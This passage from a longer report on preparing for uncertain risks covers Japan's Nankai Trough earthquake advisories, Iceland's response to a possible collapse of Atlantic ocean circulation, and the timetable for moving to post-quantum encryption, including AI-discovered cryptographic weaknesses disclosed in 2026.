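The odds come from counting past earthquakes. The Central Disaster Management Council counted 96 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 or more worldwide since 1900. Twelve of them, or about one in eight, were followed within a week by another of similar size in a neighbouring area. Of 1,368 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more, 24 (1.8 per cent) were followed within a week by one at least as large in the same place. That second earthquake need not be a megaquake, so the odds behind an advisory are lower still. The Japan Times (2024) puts them at 0.5 to 0.6 per cent for the week. The official long-term estimate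 at the time, 70 to 80 per cent over 30 years, is roughly 0.1 per cent a week if the risk is spread evenly. An advisory therefore means that the risk is at least five times its usual level but still very small.

The one-week period partly reflects how long people are willing to stay away from home. In a newspaper survey that the council used, 41 per cent of 415 Shizuoka residents said they would leave home if the other half of the trough had ruptured and the agency described the risk to their own half. Of those, 62 per cent would stay away for no more than about a week. The risk falls quickly in the first days but does not end, as the two-year gap between the 1940s earthquakes shows. Matsuura's automatic expiry has in effect become the rule, so officials do not have to declare the coast safe.

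Seismologists have criticised the new system too. Ishibashi doubted that worldwide averages reveal much about one particular trough. Robert Geller, a long-standing opponent of the 1978 law, objected to the slow-slip trigger because nobody has shown how to tell a slip that leads to a great earthquake from one that does not. The council conceded that it could not quantify that risk. The South China Morning Post's *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026) reports a later seabed study that found the trough's locked zone far more changeable than scientists had believed. That makes an "unusual" slip harder to define. The slow-slip trigger still has the old law's weakness, though it leads to a far milder response.

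Notices that depend on a visible trigger can also miss an earthquake. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen point out that a magnitude 6.0 shock preceded the magnitude 7.0 Kumamoto earthquake of 2016 by about 28 hours. A foreshock that small would not set off a Nankai notice, and many great earthquakes have no obvious foreshock.

### The first advisory

On 8 August 2024, at about 4.43 pm, an earthquake struck off Miyazaki, at the western end of the trough. The final estimate of its magnitude was 7.1. The agency announced an investigation at 5 pm, the experts met half an hour later, and the first megaquake advisory followed at 7.15 pm, as Naoshi Hirata (平田) recounts in *はじめて発表された南海トラフ地震臨時情報*. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and the government told 707 municipalities to review their preparations. Some trains ran more slowly, and several resorts closed their beaches at the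 height of the summer holidays. The advisory expired on 15 August without a megaquake.

Hirata, who had chaired the 2017 working group, admits that the public did not properly understand the notice and that it caused some confusion. People had to strike a difficult balance between taking the risk more seriously than usual and going on with their lives. Geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, quoted in TRT World's *Japan's 'megaquake' warning, explained*, stressed that a second earthquake remains unlikely even after a first one has raised the odds.

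Hashimoto thought the odds too low to justify the disruption, and feared that regular advisories would make people complacent. He wanted them to stay prepared all the time. On his figures, about 199 in every 200 advisories will be false alarms, a higher share than for asteroid warnings at the 1 per cent trigger. That is tolerable if an advisory only makes people check their water supplies, but harder to defend if it makes them cancel hotel bookings. Much of the cost in 2024 came from businesses and local authorities that had to decide for themselves how cautious to be. In a 2017 survey of mayors in Shizuoka and Kochi prefectures, about half had already said they wanted something like the old declaration, because uncertain information made a uniform response more necessary.

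Later alerts have been similar. In January 2025 the agency investigated another earthquake off Miyazaki, found that it was below magnitude 7.0, and ended the investigation that night. Northern Japan has had a comparable advisory since 2022, which the agency first issued in December 2025, after a strong earthquake off Aomori. WSOC-TV's *7.7 quake hits north of Japan; brings slightly elevated risk of mega-quake* reports another slight rise in risk there. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* reports that an earthquake in Aichi prefecture in November 2026 injured 24 people and revived fears about the Nankai Trough, days after Japan opened a new national disaster management agency.

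### Two official probabilities

The long-term odds have been no easier to explain. The government's Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of a Nankai megaquake within 30 years at 60 to 70 per cent in 2013 and had raised it to about 80 per cent by January 2025 (Xinhua, *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%*, 2025). The figure rose because the committee's model increases the probability with every year that passes without an earthquake, not because of any new sign of danger.

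In September 2025 the committee replaced this figure with two ranges, which JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) explains:

| 30-year probability | Method |
|---|---|
| About 60 to 90 per cent or higher | Combines the timing of past earthquakes with how far three of them lifted the land at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku |
| 20 to 50 per cent | Uses only the timing of past earthquakes, as the committee does for other faults |

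The first method assumes that a smaller slip releases less strain, so the next earthquake comes sooner. The last pair of earthquakes, in the 1940s, was rather small, which raises the estimated probability. Critics had complained that the port measurements contained errors and that only the Nankai Trough was treated this way. The committee could not show that either method was scientifically better, so it published both ranges, but it advised people to emphasise the higher one on the principle of acting when in doubt. That advice is a judgement about the consequences of being unprepared, and publishing both ranges let readers see that it was not a scientific finding.

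Tokyo Weekender reports that Shizuoka's mayor, Takashi Namba, called the gap between the figures "extremely confusing", and that the mayor of Tokoname feared it would weaken preparations. Their main difficulty was persuading residents to prepare, since someone who hears "20 per cent" may put off strengthening a house.

The plans themselves depended much less on the probability. Japan's planners start from a fixed case, the damage that the worst earthquake could do, much as the Dutch planners worked from fixed rises in sea level. In July 2025 the government set out to cut the worst-case death toll of 298,000 by 80 per cent within ten years, with tsunami shelters, stronger buildings and better drills, none of which requires knowing when the earthquake will come. Early evacuation alone could reduce tsunami deaths from more than 200,000 to about 90,000, according to *Damage Projections for Nankai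 Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes*.

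## Collapse of Atlantic ocean circulation: Iceland's national security response

In 2025, Iceland's government brought the risk of a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) before its National Security Council, while oceanographers were still arguing about whether and when it might happen. The AMOC is the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Nobody has witnessed a collapse, whereas Japan has centuries of written records of great earthquakes. The AMOC last stopped, or weakened sharply, near the end of the last ice age.

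### How the circulation could stop

Warm, salty water flows north from the tropics. In the far North Atlantic it loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks, then returns south thousands of metres down. Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* puts the average flow between Florida and the Canary Islands at about 17 sverdrups (Sv), or 17 million cubic metres of water a second. This flow carries as much heat as a million power stations produce, which helps to keep northern Europe mild.

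Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salty water of the North Atlantic, making it lighter and less likely to sink. The circulation then slows and brings less salt from the tropics, which leaves the water even less salty. In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a system can have two stable states. Once it has switched to the weaker state, restoring the original conditions does not switch it back.

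More recent modelling suggests that warm air, not meltwater, would start the process. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, report that changes in heat exchange over the regions where surface water mixes downwards are at least ten times as important as changes in fresh water, even counting Greenland's melt. Warming makes the surface water too light to mix with the water below, and the loss of salt then makes it lighter still. In the models, this deep mixing fails over 20 to 30 years, while the circulation may take 50 to 100 years to shut down.

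Researchers at the University of Exeter cite sediment cores and corals as evidence that the Atlantic circulation shut down or weakened about 12,000 years ago. Antena 3's *Islanda simulează un posibil dezastru climatic, provocat de colapsul AMOC* mentions an earlier near-total stop about 17,500 years ago. These episodes show that the circulation can fail, but they happened in an ice-age climate, so they are weak evidence of how much warming would stop it today.

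### Why the projections disagree

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, considers a collapse before 2100 unlikely. Keating describes several studies that support or challenge this view:

| What researchers examined | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Standard climate models run to 2100 (IPCC, 2021) | The AMOC weakens by 24 per cent with low emissions and 39 per cent with very high ones. The IPCC has "medium confidence" that it will not collapse abruptly |
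| Sea surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic (2023) | A collapse between 2037 and 2109 |
| 34 models with varying amounts of greenhouse gas and fresh water (2025) | A collapse this century is unlikely, because winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water up |
| Models run beyond 2100 (2025) | The AMOC shuts down after 2100 in 67 per cent of runs with very high emissions, 30 per cent with medium and 25 per cent with low |

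The 2023 study by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen is the easiest to doubt. A system close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations last longer. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen looked for this pattern in a single temperature record, which they used as a proxy for the whole circulation. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) notes critics' objection that ordinary random variation can produce the same pattern. Niklas Boers, who published a similar warning in 2021, told Keating that the method cannot predict a date.

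Other results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" in different ways. The study of 34 models counted an AMOC below 6 Sv as collapsed. Other researchers define collapse as passing the point after which a shutdown is almost unavoidable, even if it takes another century. By that definition, an AMOC still flowing at 12 Sv in 2100 could already be collapsing, but most model runs would not show the shutdown because they stop that year to save computing time.

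The strength of the current can also be a misleading sign of whether it will collapse. In *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change*, van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues (2024) ran one model twice under moderate emissions, adding a different amount of fresh water each time. In one run the AMOC had weakened by 36 per cent by the 2090s but later recovered. In the other it had weakened by only 31 per cent by then, yet it collapsed after 2150. The run that recovered had a realistic current but unrealistic transport of fresh water in the South Atlantic. The run that collapsed had realistic freshwater transport but an unrealistic current, so which outcome is more believable depends on which of these errors matters more.

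van Westen and colleagues suggest monitoring the surface water between 40 and 60 degrees north instead. Over a full year, heat loss and other exchanges at the surface must make this water denser on balance. Once they make it lighter, the models' sinking cannot last. Using this indicator, they estimated that the AMOC would tip at about 3 °C of global warming, and a later study lowered the figure to 2.5 °C. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) suggests the world could reach 2.5 °C around 2060, and argues that the speed of warming matters as well as the level.

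All these estimates rely on models, and the percentages in the table are shares of model runs, not probabilities. Researchers long suspected that the models made the AMOC too stable. In November 2026, Sanchez-Franks and Drijfhout, who had led the study of runs beyond 2100, asked whether recent models make it too unstable. Some of these models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases, and most are too coarse to show the eddies that move heat and salt around. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks want other researchers to check the models, but do not conclude that they are probably wrong.

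Measurements have not settled the matter either. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (Rahmstorf and Caesar, 2026) reports that the RAPID array, a line of instruments moored across the Atlantic since 2004, shows the flow falling by about 0.95 Sv a decade. If there were no real trend, chance alone would produce an apparent trend at least that large about 17 per cent of the time. On the scale suggested for Dutch sea-level planning, that is a weak signal, enough to justify research but not construction.

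Rahmstorf and Caesar make a stronger case by adding indirect evidence, such as a patch of ocean south of Greenland that has cooled for over a century while the rest of the world warmed. All eleven records they list point to a weakening, six of them at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But several depend on models to convert temperature or salt into a flow of water. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks think detecting a trend probably takes 30 to 70 years of direct measurements. RAPID will not have that many until some time between 2034 and 2074, and the AMOC could pass its tipping point before then.

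### From a briefing to the National Security Council

In October 2024, 44 scientists published an open letter in Reykjavik asking the Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate, to take the risk of collapse seriously (Icelandic Met Office, *Continued greenhouse gas emissions could trigger a regional cooling around the North*, 2024). In August 2025 a new study alarmed Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, Iceland's minister for the environment, energy and climate, and he briefed the government. The study was probably Drijfhout's, which examined model runs beyond 2100, since Jóhannsson later cited such research. The National Security Council took up the matter in September, according to Avaz's *Ključni sistem okeanskih struja mogao bi se urušiti*.

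The prime minister chairs the council, which had already held a conference that April on the sea's importance to national security (Þjóðaröryggisráð (2025)). Jóhannsson told Reuters that the current's possible collapse was the first specific climate phenomenon formally brought before the council as a possible existential threat. Withers and Jacobsen report in *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse* that ministries would be on alert and coordinate a response.

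Accounts differ on what the ministries must do. El Español's *Islandia marca las normas* (2026) reported that Iceland had declared a national emergency and that the law now obliged every ministry to draw up urgent contingency plans. Jóhannsson, interviewed in 420ppm's *Collapse of the AMOC*, described a looser arrangement, in which the council's involvement lets the government bring together the ministries and agencies responsible for civil protection, energy, transport, food and foreign affairs, and plan further ahead. He mentioned no legal duty to write an AMOC plan, and said the government was still examining whether it needed one.

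### What the Climate Council asked for

On 29 April 2026 the Climate Council, which advises the government, sent Jóhannsson a memo saying that the AMOC could weaken by about half this century and that nobody knew how much it could weaken before collapsing. The council urged the government to explain the consequences of treating a collapse as a security matter and to show that the step was more than symbolic (Thorsson (2026), in *Iceland’s Climate Council warns AMOC collapse demands action now*).

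Vísir's *„Afgerandi vísbendingar“ um veikingu AMOC kalli á stórauknar aðgerðir* reports that the memo also cast doubt on warning systems, since an alarm would probably come too late to prevent a collapse if the AMOC passes its tipping point some time beforehand. The council therefore called for much faster emissions cuts now, a formal risk assessment, and a study of the economic and social effects.

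The government has answered only part of this. Jóhannsson had already appointed a working group from the University of Iceland, the Met Office and the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute to review the science and propose a response. By November 2026, scientists had delivered preliminary findings and the government was putting more money into ocean monitoring, but it still could not say what a collapse would cost the country (Teige (2026), in *Iceland Puts More Money Into Ocean Monitoring*). The firmest deadline is 2028, when the government is due to finish a general policy on preparing for natural disasters.

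On 15 October the environment ministry also held an exercise on how Iceland would cope if the AMOC stopped. This may have been the Reykjavik session of a series that the British think tank Strategic Climate Risks Initiative and two universities ran that autumn in four European capitals and Washington. Participants had to respond to a severe European winter in 2030–31 and the prospect of the AMOC weakening by 30 per cent by 2050. According to TRT Haber's *100 uzman Atlantik akıntısının çöküşünü canlandırdı*, specialists said that the weakening was somewhat fast and that such a winter would probably need other causes too. Miljö & Utveckling's *Europa övar inför kollaps av havsströmmar* reports that the dangers identified in the exercises included a political one, that people might take extreme cold as a reason to stop cutting emissions.

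### Iceland's neighbours

Other governments have mostly paid for research. In late 2025 Norway's environment ministry said it wanted to understand the possible collapse better before deciding whether to call it a security risk. A year later Ulltveit-Moe (2026) was still asking in *Island øver på det utenkelige* whether Norway was as well prepared as Iceland.

Britain told Reuters it was following reports that an abrupt collapse was unlikely this century, but it was spending more than £81 million on research into climate tipping points. In 2024 a minister had told parliament that the government had not assessed the effects of a slowdown or collapse. Digi24's *Europa se pregătește pentru un dezastru „de neimaginat”* reports that British officials have since taken part in the exercises.

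The Nordic Council of Ministers funded a workshop of 60 experts in October 2025. In their report, published in February 2026, the experts called for lower emissions, better monitoring and more preparation (Icelandic Met Office's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026)). They also recommended further research into deliberate intervention in the climate, according to SRM360's *AMOC PRIMER* (2026). Member governments can ignore these recommendations, whereas Iceland has a named minister and a council led by the prime minister to deal with the risk.

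### No trigger yet

Iceland has not set a trigger. Jóhannsson told 420ppm that thresholds for emergency planning were "not mature enough to discuss". He expected the government to act on several kinds of evidence together, such as a sustained weakening of the circulation, more fresh water and signs of declining stability, because waiting for one definitive signal would be dangerous.

Any trigger for cutting emissions might come too late to prevent a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), because cuts take decades to slow warming and nobody can yet measure how close the AMOC is to tipping. But if a shutdown takes 50 to 100 years, Iceland could still prepare for the consequences in stages, adjusting its spending on harbours, farming and heating as conditions change.

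A failure of deep mixing could trigger that work, but the trigger would need careful wording. Mixing in the Labrador Sea, west of Greenland, shut down temporarily between 2021 and 2023. In the models, the AMOC shuts down only after mixing has stopped everywhere, including the Nordic Seas, so a trigger based on one sea could easily cause a false alarm. Officials could agree now to start a review if mixing fails in several seas over several winters, without claiming to know that a collapse must follow.

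Even with a good warning, a small country can only do so much. Stocks of food and fuel would help if sea ice blocked shipping for a winter, but they cannot replace a fishery or make up for a permanently colder climate. Vísir mentions estimates that Iceland's average temperature could fall by as much as nine degrees. Jóhannsson concedes that adaptation might become extremely expensive or impossible, and Iceland's own emissions are too small to affect the outcome much, which leaves diplomacy. He raised the AMOC at the UN climate summit in 2025, and his ministry took it to the Arctic Circle assembly in Reykjavik in October 2026 (Iceland Review's *Iceland Brings Atlantic Current Risks to Arctic Circle* (2026)). These efforts may get other countries to listen, but there is little sign so far that they have changed anyone else's emissions.

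### Whether the label overstates the risk

Calling a collapse an existential threat can make a disputed projection sound like a forecast. El Español, for example, wrote of a "national emergency", then explained in the same article that Iceland had not declared a state of emergency for its population. Stefan Rahmstorf, who wants governments to do more, complains that the media alternate between reporting studies that "prove" the AMOC is weakening and studies that "prove" it is not. If the next few results are reassuring, Icelanders may decide that their government raised a false alarm.

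Jóhannsson replies that governments prepare for eruptions and epidemics without knowing when they will come. He told Politico that nobody could say for certain if or when the AMOC would collapse, but that "responsible governments do not wait for certainty" (Common Dreams, *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse Warn of 'Severe Social and...*).

His argument is convincing for what Iceland has done so far, because a working group, an exercise and more ocean monitoring are cheap and would be worth having even if the AMOC proved resilient. The label would be harder to defend if the government used it to justify something costly, such as rebuilding ports for sea ice, before assessing the risk. For now, the Climate Council's complaint is more serious. Iceland has yet to work out what a collapse would do to the country, even though it has attracted international attention for treating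 one as a threat to its existence.

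## Quantum code-breaking: replacing encryption before the machine exists

Governments preparing for quantum computers have set several deadlines, whereas Iceland has no fixed date by which it must be ready for a change in the Atlantic. As far as anyone knows, no quantum computer can yet do serious harm, but a large enough one could break the encryption that protects bank payments, medical records and state secrets. Replacing that encryption takes so long that officials set the deadlines without waiting for a trigger. In December 2026, the US government revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, and the replacement programme proved useful against this danger too, although it was not designed for it.

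### What the machine would do

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over the open internet. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest systems, depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Newer systems use a different hard problem, based on elliptic curves. Both kinds also provide digital signatures, which prove who issued a document or a software update.

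In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do both reverse calculations quickly. For RSA, Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep only the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. The remainder halfway through the pattern is the second one, 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours usually share a factor with the original number, and an ordinary computer can easily extract it.

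A typical RSA key has more than 600 digits, and no ordinary computer can find the length of the pattern for a number that large in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can work on a vast number of powers at once, then use interference to cancel almost everything except information about the pattern's length.

An attacker can copy encrypted messages now, store them and decrypt them once a capable enough quantum computer exists, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive systems, says adversaries are already doing this, in a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

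### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the old encryption, and z the years until a machine can break it. Some data will be exposed if:

x + y > z

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 8 years, and a machine that can break the current encryption is built in 12. The last message sent under the old system goes out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18. The machine can decrypt it from year 12, so it is exposed for 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 years. A message sent today is safe because it needs to stay secret only until year 10, but messages sent under the old system after year 2 will still need to be secret when the machine is built.

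This resembles the calculation for a dike, with the secrecy period added to the lead time. To protect everything in this example, the work should have started six years ago. Real figures may be worse. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. If data must stay secret for 10 years, the machine would have to be at least 20 years away to protect all of it. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told federal agencies that the machine might arrive in the coming decade (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

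There is usually more time to replace signatures, because a forger needs the machine at the moment of forging. With x at zero, eight years of work fit into the twelve available with four to spare. The exception is equipment with a signature check built into its hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that such parts may be difficult or impossible to update. A device that will stay in service for 15 years therefore needs a quantum-resistant check when it is bought.

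### A date instead of a trigger

A signpost like the Dutch ones would be little use here. The obvious choice is the largest number a quantum computer has factored. That number is still tiny, and it could stay tiny until engineers learn to correct the machine's errors on a large scale, after which it might jump. A foreign intelligence service with a working machine would also have strong reason to hide it.

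As quantum computers improve, the estimated size of the machine needed to break encryption is falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. By 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million could do it in less than a week. A paper published on 23 November 2026 used AI-assisted optimisation to make such an attack more efficient still, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

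Experts disagree about when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist. In an annual survey that Mosca helps run, specialists' estimates of the chance of one within ten years have ranged from very unlikely to better than even. A deadline for replacing encryption, like the Dutch reviews every six years, lets work proceed despite this disagreement, and manufacturers know when their products must be ready.

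Deadlines have drawbacks too. Whoever sets the date knows no more than the forecasters do, and a distant date is easy to ignore. The money spent to meet a deadline may also be wasted. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035.

### From a competition to deadlines

The move to quantum-resistant encryption began with a mathematical result and an agency that writes technical standards, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than with an attack. The previous overhaul of internet encryption followed a shock. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) traces the spread of encrypted web connections to the revelation of mass surveillance in 2013.

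| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | NIST opens a competition for algorithms that can resist both ordinary and quantum computers |
| May 2022 | A presidential memorandum sets 2035 as the target for moving the federal government to new encryption |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| 22 June 2026 | Executive Order 14412 sets earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems |
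| 24 June 2026 | Vought's memo, M-26-15, divides the work into five phases |
| 27 October 2026 | NIST publishes its roadmap for retiring the old algorithms |

NIST chose four algorithms in 2022 and published three of them as standards in 2024 (Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post quantum encryption standards*). ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA provide digital signatures. NIST included SLH-DSA because it rests on different mathematics from the others. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, promised further backups in case of unknown leaps in quantum mathematics, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. In 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup to ML-KEM, and in May 2026 it advanced nine more signature candidates to a third round (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography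 Transition Report*).

The executive order gave the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to adopt new ways of agreeing on keys, and until the end of 2031 to adopt new signatures. Keys come first because stolen messages are already at risk. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, but Vought's memo keeps 2035 for the remaining systems. Its five phases are:

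1. Find out where agencies use vulnerable encryption, and plan its replacement (2026–27).
2. Run pilots and move some priority systems early (2027–28).
3. Change how the priority systems agree on keys (2028–30).
4. Change their signatures (2031).
5. Move everything else, taking account of risk and of what vendors can supply (by 2035).

NIST's roadmap, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), will "deprecate" the old algorithms after 2030, which means that organisations may still use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The final version applies the 2030 date to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Like the later cuts in the Montreal Protocol, these changes take effect unless somebody acts to stop them.

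It is hard to prove what persuaded Washington to bring the dates forward. The falling estimates made 2035 look late, and large companies were planning to move sooner. Google, for example, had a target of 2029. The order warned that quantum computing was advancing and that foreign actors might already be collecting encrypted data, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The order made Vought's office and the National Cyber Director responsible for coordination, with technical help from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

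Britain and the European Union settled on similar dates, though theirs are mostly recommendations:

| | Plans ready | Most important systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | October 2026 | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| Britain | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |

Governments read the same research and buy from the same suppliers, so they have good reasons to choose matching dates. Their agreement on 2035 is therefore not independent evidence about when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive.

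### How far the work had got

The American plans were due on 22 October 2026, 120 days after Vought's memo. They had to align with NIST's roadmap, but the final version came out five days after the deadline, so agencies had to work from a 2024 draft. That month the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that agencies had not prepared adequately and, for instance, had not fully identified their vulnerable systems (The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026)). Some were still on this first step four years after the 2035 target was set.

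The public web had moved much faster. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reported that new encryption protected over 35 per cent of its human traffic in 2025. By December 2026 the figure was 73 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. A few companies control the main browsers and web services and can update them remotely, so they can change encryption for millions of people without their noticing. As with CFCs, change is easier when only a few firms have to act.

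However, the percentages overstate how far the transition has progressed. They cover how computers agree on keys, but not digital signatures, which have lagged, or the internal networks of hospitals, railways and ministries. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in 2025 that the whole change would make "fixing the Millennium Bug look easy" (NCSC's *Preparing for post-quantum threat will make "fixing the Millennium Bug look easy"*).

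### A theoretical attack on the new standards

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids seem very hard even for quantum computers. Both standards use grids with extra structure, which makes the standards more efficient but might also help an attacker.

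An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than it does with older methods. AI models also wrote computer-checkable proofs of the results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

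A method that wins on huge problems can still lose badly on real ones. Take two invented attacks on a problem of size n. The older attack needs 2 to the power n steps, and the newer one needs 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴:

| Size of problem (n) | Power of 2 for the older attack | Power of 2 for the newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 160,000 |

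At the smallest size, the newer attack is far too slow to be useful. The two attacks are equally fast at 65,536, and the newer one is faster only above that size. Anthropic's algorithm has the same drawback. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that even 2 to the power 1,000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of the standards. The algorithm gains its advantage as the individual blocks of a lattice grow, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding more blocks of the same size (IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026)).

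The panel expected improvements to the attack but could not say whether they would ever threaten the real standards. It advised everyone to continue the transition, since waiting would leave them relying longer on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

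The way the news came out caused more trouble than the result. Anthropic had shown its work to several cryptographers on 16 November. On 29 November one of its researchers posted a link to the panel's new website, which warned of a significant incident. People speculated that AI had broken the encryption protecting banks and cryptocurrencies. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners and later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). The asteroid network had decided beforehand who would announce what, whereas the cryptographers' panel was only days old.

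### Undisclosed weaknesses in the old encryption

In a separate and more urgent warning two days later, on 2 December, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to new encryption immediately. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some encryption now in use. It called this a "significant threat", in addition to the existing concern about quantum computers. Nine technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice the same day.

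Also on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is compatible with the call for haste, because an attack may be too costly or too narrow to endanger most people today and still leave too little time for a transition that takes a decade. The public had to take both statements on trust, because nobody had published the discoveries.

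OpenAI and Anthropic gave a fuller account on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies were bringing forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

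They did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the public statements that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the government had mentioned no major advance in quantum hardware. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this.

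If Valsorda is right, z in Mosca's inequality no longer depends on when engineers build a quantum computer. If a practical attack arrived in 2 years instead of 12 and the other figures stayed the same, the last data sent under the old system would be exposed for 16 years instead of 6. Even messages sent today would be readable for the last 8 of the 10 years they must stay secret.

Publishing the methods would help attackers, but secrecy has drawbacks too. Attackers can learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to find, and outsiders took about a day to start narrowing down where. Without the details, other cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. With asteroid 2024 YR4, anyone could compare the odds from three centres. Here the best outside confirmation is from Whitehouse, who called the discovery "valid" and said that it concerned algorithms in current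 use (CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*).

### Two responses to the same warning

On 3 December NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical systems, and repeated its confidence in the new standards. It also intends to retire the old algorithms earlier than scheduled in its roadmap, which was then five weeks old, but it has not yet given new dates.

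Britain kept its timetable. Whitehouse said the NCSC thought the dates were sufficient to manage the risk but would keep them under review, and he encouraged organisations to go faster if they could. He said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had the new protection, so people need not worry about their bank accounts. The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the 2031 timeline "too long" (LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*).

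Outsiders cannot judge which government is right without knowing what resources the attack requires. The practical argument for the British position is that an organisation that rushes may break its own services or install new encryption badly. But the NCSC set its dates with quantum computers in mind, and a new attack that runs on ordinary computers would be a good reason to recalculate them. Keeping the dates is easier to defend for a small firm whose software updates automatically than for a ministry with secrets to protect.

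### The value of being able to switch

The programme helped against a danger its deadlines had not accounted for. NIST had taken eight years to go from a competition to the first standards. If it had waited for a visible quantum threat, the NSA would have had nothing to recommend in December 2026, and most web traffic would still have relied only on the old mathematics.

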